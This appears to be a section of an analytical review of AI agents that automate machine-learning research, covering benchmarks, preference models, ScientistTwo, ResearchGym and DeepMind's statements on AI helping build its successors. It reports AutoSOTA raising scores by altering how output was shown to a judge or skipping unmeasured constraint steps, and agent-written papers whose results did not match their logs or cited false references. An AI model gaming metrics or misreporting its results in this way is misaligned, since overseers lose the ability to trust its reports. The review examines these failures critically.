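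### Comparing candidates before running them

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and two British universities, measures this skill more directly, for programs instead of written ideas. It adds a selection step to AIRA's greedy agent. The agent writes 15 candidate changes at a time instead of one, and a language model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The model sees each candidate's plan and code, along with earlier programs and their scores. The agent runs only the winner.

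Foster and colleagues' research preference model is an ordinary language model with no extra training. In a second version, the model spends about five minutes running pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data, before it chooses.

Both versions ran on 20 machine-learning tasks, with ten runs per task. Each run had 24 hours on one graphics processor. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the candidates and chose among them. A score of 1 matches the best published result.

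| How the agent chooses among 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model reads them | 0.711 |
| A model reads them and runs pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| It runs all of them and keeps the best | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper limit, because the time spent running the losing candidates didn't count towards the 24 hours. Reading alone closed about 40% of the gap between random choice and that limit, and pilot experiments closed about 70%. Both versions reached the random-choice score in roughly 15 hours instead of 24. But the evidence for an improvement is fairly weak. A run with either version beat a run without it about 59% of the time, and the 95% confidence intervals start just above 50%.

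Unlike AIM's removal tests, this experiment isolates the effect of the model's choices, but it compares them with random choices rather than with a rule that uses past scores. The agent also keeps its fixed rule for deciding which program to build on, and the model makes only the decision that requires reading.

Foster and colleagues also tested how accurately a model could predict which of two programs from earlier runs would lead to the better result after further development. On 1,000 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model AIM uses, was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the best of 15 candidates won each comparison with that probability, it would win a four-round tournament about 21% of the time, while a random pick would select it 7% of the time. The test left out pairs with nearly equal results. On a similar set that included them, GPT-5 was right only 59% of the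 time.

AIM's model may do worse than this, because it has to judge a short proposal before any code exists. Accuracy also varied with the reasons a model gave for its choice. Models were right 68.3% of the time when they cited earlier results and 62.4% when they didn't. They were right 64.7% of the time when they argued from the design of the AI model in the program, compared with 67.3% when they didn't. These are correlations, but they suggest caution about rankings based on how plausible a mechanism sounds, as AIM's must be in the first round.

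Pilot experiments improved accuracy far more than combining the judgements of three leading models, which raised it only to 69.4%. Five minutes of experiments raised it to 78.5%, and four hours raised it to 84.0%.

AIM gives every idea it selects the same number of executions, with no pilot stage to screen them first. On Flash Attention, it could instead give 50 ideas three executions each, then use the other 150 on the dozen that looked best. This would rely less on the model's ability to predict results from text, but it would work only if three executions were enough to get a good idea running.

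## What success on scored tasks says about automating AI research

AIM can manage ideas only if a program can score the result of each one soon enough to guide the next choice. AIM's 60 executions on a model-training task had to fit into a day, but a single large training run for a leading model takes months, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If each test took one month, 60 tests in a row would take five years.

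People also have to do a lot of work before a task can be scored. Experts built each AutoLab task, and at least two others reviewed it. Xu and colleagues required, among other things, that a higher score always mean a better program, that the human reference solution reach its target within the time limit, and that repeated measurements agree closely. Many questions in AI research don't meet these requirements. For example, no quick test can establish whether a training method that helps a small model will also help one a hundred times larger, or whether a reasoning benchmark really measures reasoning.

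### Research that a program can score

The optimistic case rests on AutoLab's tasks being real parts of building AI models. Faster CUDA code reduces the computing needed for training, and better data selection improves what a model learns. Other tasks cover reinforcement learning, serving a model to users, and scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance changes with its size. If agents can do all of this reliably, they can take over much of what research engineers do now.

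How much that would speed up the whole of AI research depends on the work that remains. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the limit. If agents make a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If writing and tuning code takes 30% of a project and agents do it ten times faster, the whole project finishes only about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would barely raise that figure. Similarly, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. That code must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving is still worth a lot of money on a run that takes months.

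Results on small tasks may also not carry over to large ones. Xu and colleagues used small models and short training runs so that agents could try several approaches within the time limit. A faster sorting program is useful as it is, but training data selected for a model with three billion parameters may not suit a much larger one. Checking this requires a slow and costly test on the larger model, which the small task was designed to avoid.

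Scored tasks exist outside AI research too. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2025) describes a Google Research system that writes software for scientists and reached expert level on six problems. Dorfman and Brenner argue that writing custom software to test a hypothesis is slow and holds science back. Agents can speed up this step where a field already agrees on how to measure success.

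### ScientistTwo and the 107 published papers

The strongest result for the optimistic case comes from AIM's own research group. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of the same name on 107 problems from papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. The system beat the published human result on 86 of them (80%). It used Gemini 3.6 Flash for most steps and Claude Opus 4.8 for most of the coding. Three of the researchers, Jinsung Yoon, Rui Meng and Tomas Pfister, also worked on AIM.

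For each problem, ScientistTwo starts from a published method and lists its limitations. It proposes ideas to fix them and tests the most novel ones on part of the paper's benchmark. An idea that beats the original method there goes on to the full benchmark. The system tests up to about eight ideas, and later ones build on the results of earlier ones. It then removes parts of the best method one at a time to find out which matter, writes a paper, and runs further experiments in response to a simulated reviewer. On average, each problem cost $3,765 and took about two and a half days.

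The choice of problems favoured research that a program can score. Nam and colleagues took 43 papers from a collection assembled for AutoSOTA, an earlier system that tries to improve published results. They chose the other 64 from spotlight papers at the ICML 2026 conference, using AutoSOTA's filters, which include a check that the published results can be reproduced. The 80% success rate therefore applies to problems that come with working code, an established benchmark and a human method to improve.

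A language model decides whether a new method has beaten the published one. Nam and colleagues then reran the code from the 49 successful ICML projects and reproduced every reported score. The method section initially matched the code in only 38 of the 49 papers. In a final step, an agent corrected the other 11 to match their code, much as AIM's auditor rewrites an idea to fit a program.

Rerunning the code doesn't rule out luck in choosing the winner, because ScientistTwo picks its best idea by its score on the same benchmark used to report the gain. Suppose eight ideas are all as good as the published method, and random variation shifts each measurement by about 1%. The best of the eight will still appear about 1.4% better on average. This could explain some of the smaller gains, but it could not easily explain the median gain of 7.7% unless results vary by much more than 1% from run to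 run. The average gain, 25.2%, is much higher because a few problems had very large gains.

Nam and colleagues also compared ScientistTwo's papers with the human-written papers it started from. The table uses verdicts from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript and was not used in developing ScientistTwo.

| Source of the problems | Problems improved | Human papers accepted | ScientistTwo papers accepted |
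|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 33 of 38 | 76% | 76% |
| ICLR 2026 | 4 of 5 | 60% | 75% |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 49 of 64 | 97% | 69% |

The last column leaves out the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo failed. If those count as rejections, the reviewer accepted about 58% of the 107 attempts. Nine human reviewers also compared 33 of the papers with accepted papers written by humans and rated them equal overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of experiments but slightly preferred the humans' methods.

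ScientistTwo can also build on its own work. On one problem, splitting text into tokens as it arrives, it improved on the human method by 10.9%, then on its own method by 9.6% and again by 8.2%. If these gains multiply, the last method is about 32% better than the human one. Each gain was smaller than the one before, and three rounds on one problem are too few to show how long such gains continue. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system mostly makes local refinements to algorithms and does not yet consistently produce major conceptual advances.

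### When a better score is not a better method

AutoSOTA's results on the same five ICLR papers show how a system can raise a score without discovering anything new. According to Nam and colleagues, AutoSOTA reported a gain on all five, each time by changing settings in existing code. One paper presents a method for interpreting a language model's internal activity, and another model judges the output. AutoSOTA's best-scoring change was to how the output was displayed to the judge, not to the method. When AutoSOTA repeated the evaluation, the score was 0.7557, slightly below the original 0.7586.

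On another paper, AutoSOTA cut running time by 16.7% by doing fewer steps of a calculation that keeps the answers within the problem's constraints. The score didn't measure whether the answers still met those constraints.

ScientistTwo applies a stricter standard because it also checks why a method works. On a medical time-series problem, it found a version that beat the human method on five of six measures, but rejected it because ordinary training adjustments, rather than the proposed design, had produced most of the gain. Nam and colleagues have an interest in this comparison, since AutoSOTA is a rival, but the example helps to distinguish engineering from research. An engineer can use the fastest correct attention program without knowing which change made it fast, but a researcher who wants to apply the lesson to another problem has to know. AIM's evaluator measures only engineering success.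 AIM does extract lessons from its results, but it isn't required to test them by removing parts of a solution.

### Two tests of open-ended research

Agents have done much worse when they had to design a study themselves. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three general coding agents 13 broad computer science topics, such as computer vision or operating-system design. The agents chose the question, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, with short guidelines for each stage. Each agent attempted every topic three times, producing 117 papers in total.

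The Stanford reviewer and a panel of the three agents each scored the papers from 0 to 10. The reviewer read only the manuscripts, while the panel could also inspect the code and logs. Two of the researchers then examined each paper and its files.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with access to code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
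| Results or settings that didn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or inaccurate references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Judged on its manuscripts alone, Claude Code scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42). But Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. Different systems gave the scores in the first two rows, so part of the drop between them may come from stricter reviewers rather than from the code. The errors in the files are firmer evidence because reported numbers can be checked against the logs.

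More computing power didn't raise Codex's scores. On the eight topics that use graphics processors, its average fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it repeated them with eight much faster processors instead of one older one. Zhang and colleagues blame poor experimental design. An AIM solver doesn't have to design its own test, because AutoLab supplies one.

The study also makes ScientistTwo's review results less convincing. Zhang and colleagues ran the Stanford reviewer on 200 human papers from ICLR 2025 and classified its reviews as positive or negative. The reviews were positive for 76% of the accepted papers, but also for 52% of the rejected ones. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so at these rates a positive review raises the chance that a paper was accepted to only about 41%. ScientistTwo's papers passed this reviewer 72% of the time, which is weak evidence that a human conference would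 accept them. Its reproducible code and human reviews are better evidence.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, ran a test closer to AIM's setting, with a fixed problem and a program that scores the result. They took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. The agent received the data, the evaluation program and the older methods the paper had improved on, and had to find a better method of its own. The researchers blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers so it couldn't look up the answer.

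An agent running on GPT-5 beat the older methods in one of 15 attempts. Each attempt had 12 hours and $10 for calls to the model. The successful attempt, on explaining a model's predictions about time series, also did 7% better than the paper's own human-designed method. That 7% is the average of two measures, with the agent 27% better on one and 13% worse on the other.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.5, giving each up to 24 hours and $20. On average, Codex reached 62% of the human method's score and Claude Code reached 24%, counting a task without a valid result as zero. The GPT-5 agent averaged 39%.

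In a further experiment, the researchers told the GPT-5 agent the central idea of the missing method, without any code or settings. With this hint, it averaged 53% of the human score. In one reinforcement learning task, the agent described the method correctly, but the part of its program that should have generated extra training data never produced any. It scored 71, while the human method scored 4,102. For this agent, writing working code was a bigger obstacle than finding a good idea, so an idea manager alone would have helped little. AIM reduces that obstacle by letting each solver run and repair its program many times.

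ScientistTwo succeeded far more often than the ResearchGym agents, even though it had the harder task of beating each paper's new method rather than the older ones. It used newer models, spent hundreds of times more on each problem, and repeated and checked its experiments. Its problems were also different, so these studies can't show which difference mattered most. Extra time and money alone did little for the GPT-5 agent, since most of its best attempts made no further progress when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave them another 12 hours and $10.

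Both sceptical studies tested models that have since been superseded by stronger ones, so the failure rates they report are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The difference between tasks that come with a measure of success and tasks where the agent has to design one is more likely to last, because even a stronger model needs some way to find out whether its idea worked.

### Who chooses the problem

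People chose the question and the measure of success for AIM and ScientistTwo, and making those choices is a large part of research. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents' decisions with those behind 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR. Given similar background material, the agents often failed to reach the papers' key decisions. A different decision can be just as good, so the result measures how closely agents resemble human researchers rather than how well they do research.

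The physics paper *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) makes the stronger claim that people should remain responsible for judging which conjecture deserves sustained computing and what evidence would change the scientific picture. It warns that automated systems drift toward narrow studies that lead nowhere. AIM makes a similar judgement on a smaller scale when it ranks its clusters, but the final score settles whether it was right, whereas a scientist choosing between two fields of study may wait years to find out.

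Checking ideas becomes a more pressing problem as they get easier to generate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. For AutoLab's 36 tasks, experts solved this problem by building the evaluators in advance.

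### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

If automated research were already speeding up AI development a great deal, the effect should be visible inside the companies that build the models. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has recently made two statements about this. Neither is about AIM, which comes from Google Cloud AI Research, a different part of Google.

In October 2026, DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

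That percentage depends on how DeepMind defined full autonomy. 凤凰网 explains that AI did most of the writing in 91.3% of code changes, but DeepMind counted a change as fully autonomous only if a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. Only 11.9% qualified. A change that needed three short messages therefore falls into the same group as one that a person largely rewrote. The figure shows that people still take part in most changes, but it doesn't measure how much of their time this takes.

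On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more optimistic account. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI systems now help researchers design, train and debug new models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs without people.

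The two statements can both be true. AI may be doing work that would otherwise have required more DeepMind staff, which would help keep progress steady without speeding it up. AI's effect on progress may also have grown between the period covered by the October report and the release of the later Gemini 4 models, the last of which came out on 18 November. But the October statement rests on a measured trend, while the press accounts of the interview give no figure for how much AI contributed. Neither distinguishes work like AutoLab's tasks from choosing what to build.

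### The reception of AIM

A search of preprint titles in December 2026 found no other paper about AIM, and therefore no published replication, application or criticism. The search would miss papers that discuss AIM but don't name it in the title, and it did not cover news or blogs. Choi and colleagues report no use of AIM on Google's own models or systems. Without AIM's code, another team would have to rebuild the system before testing the results.
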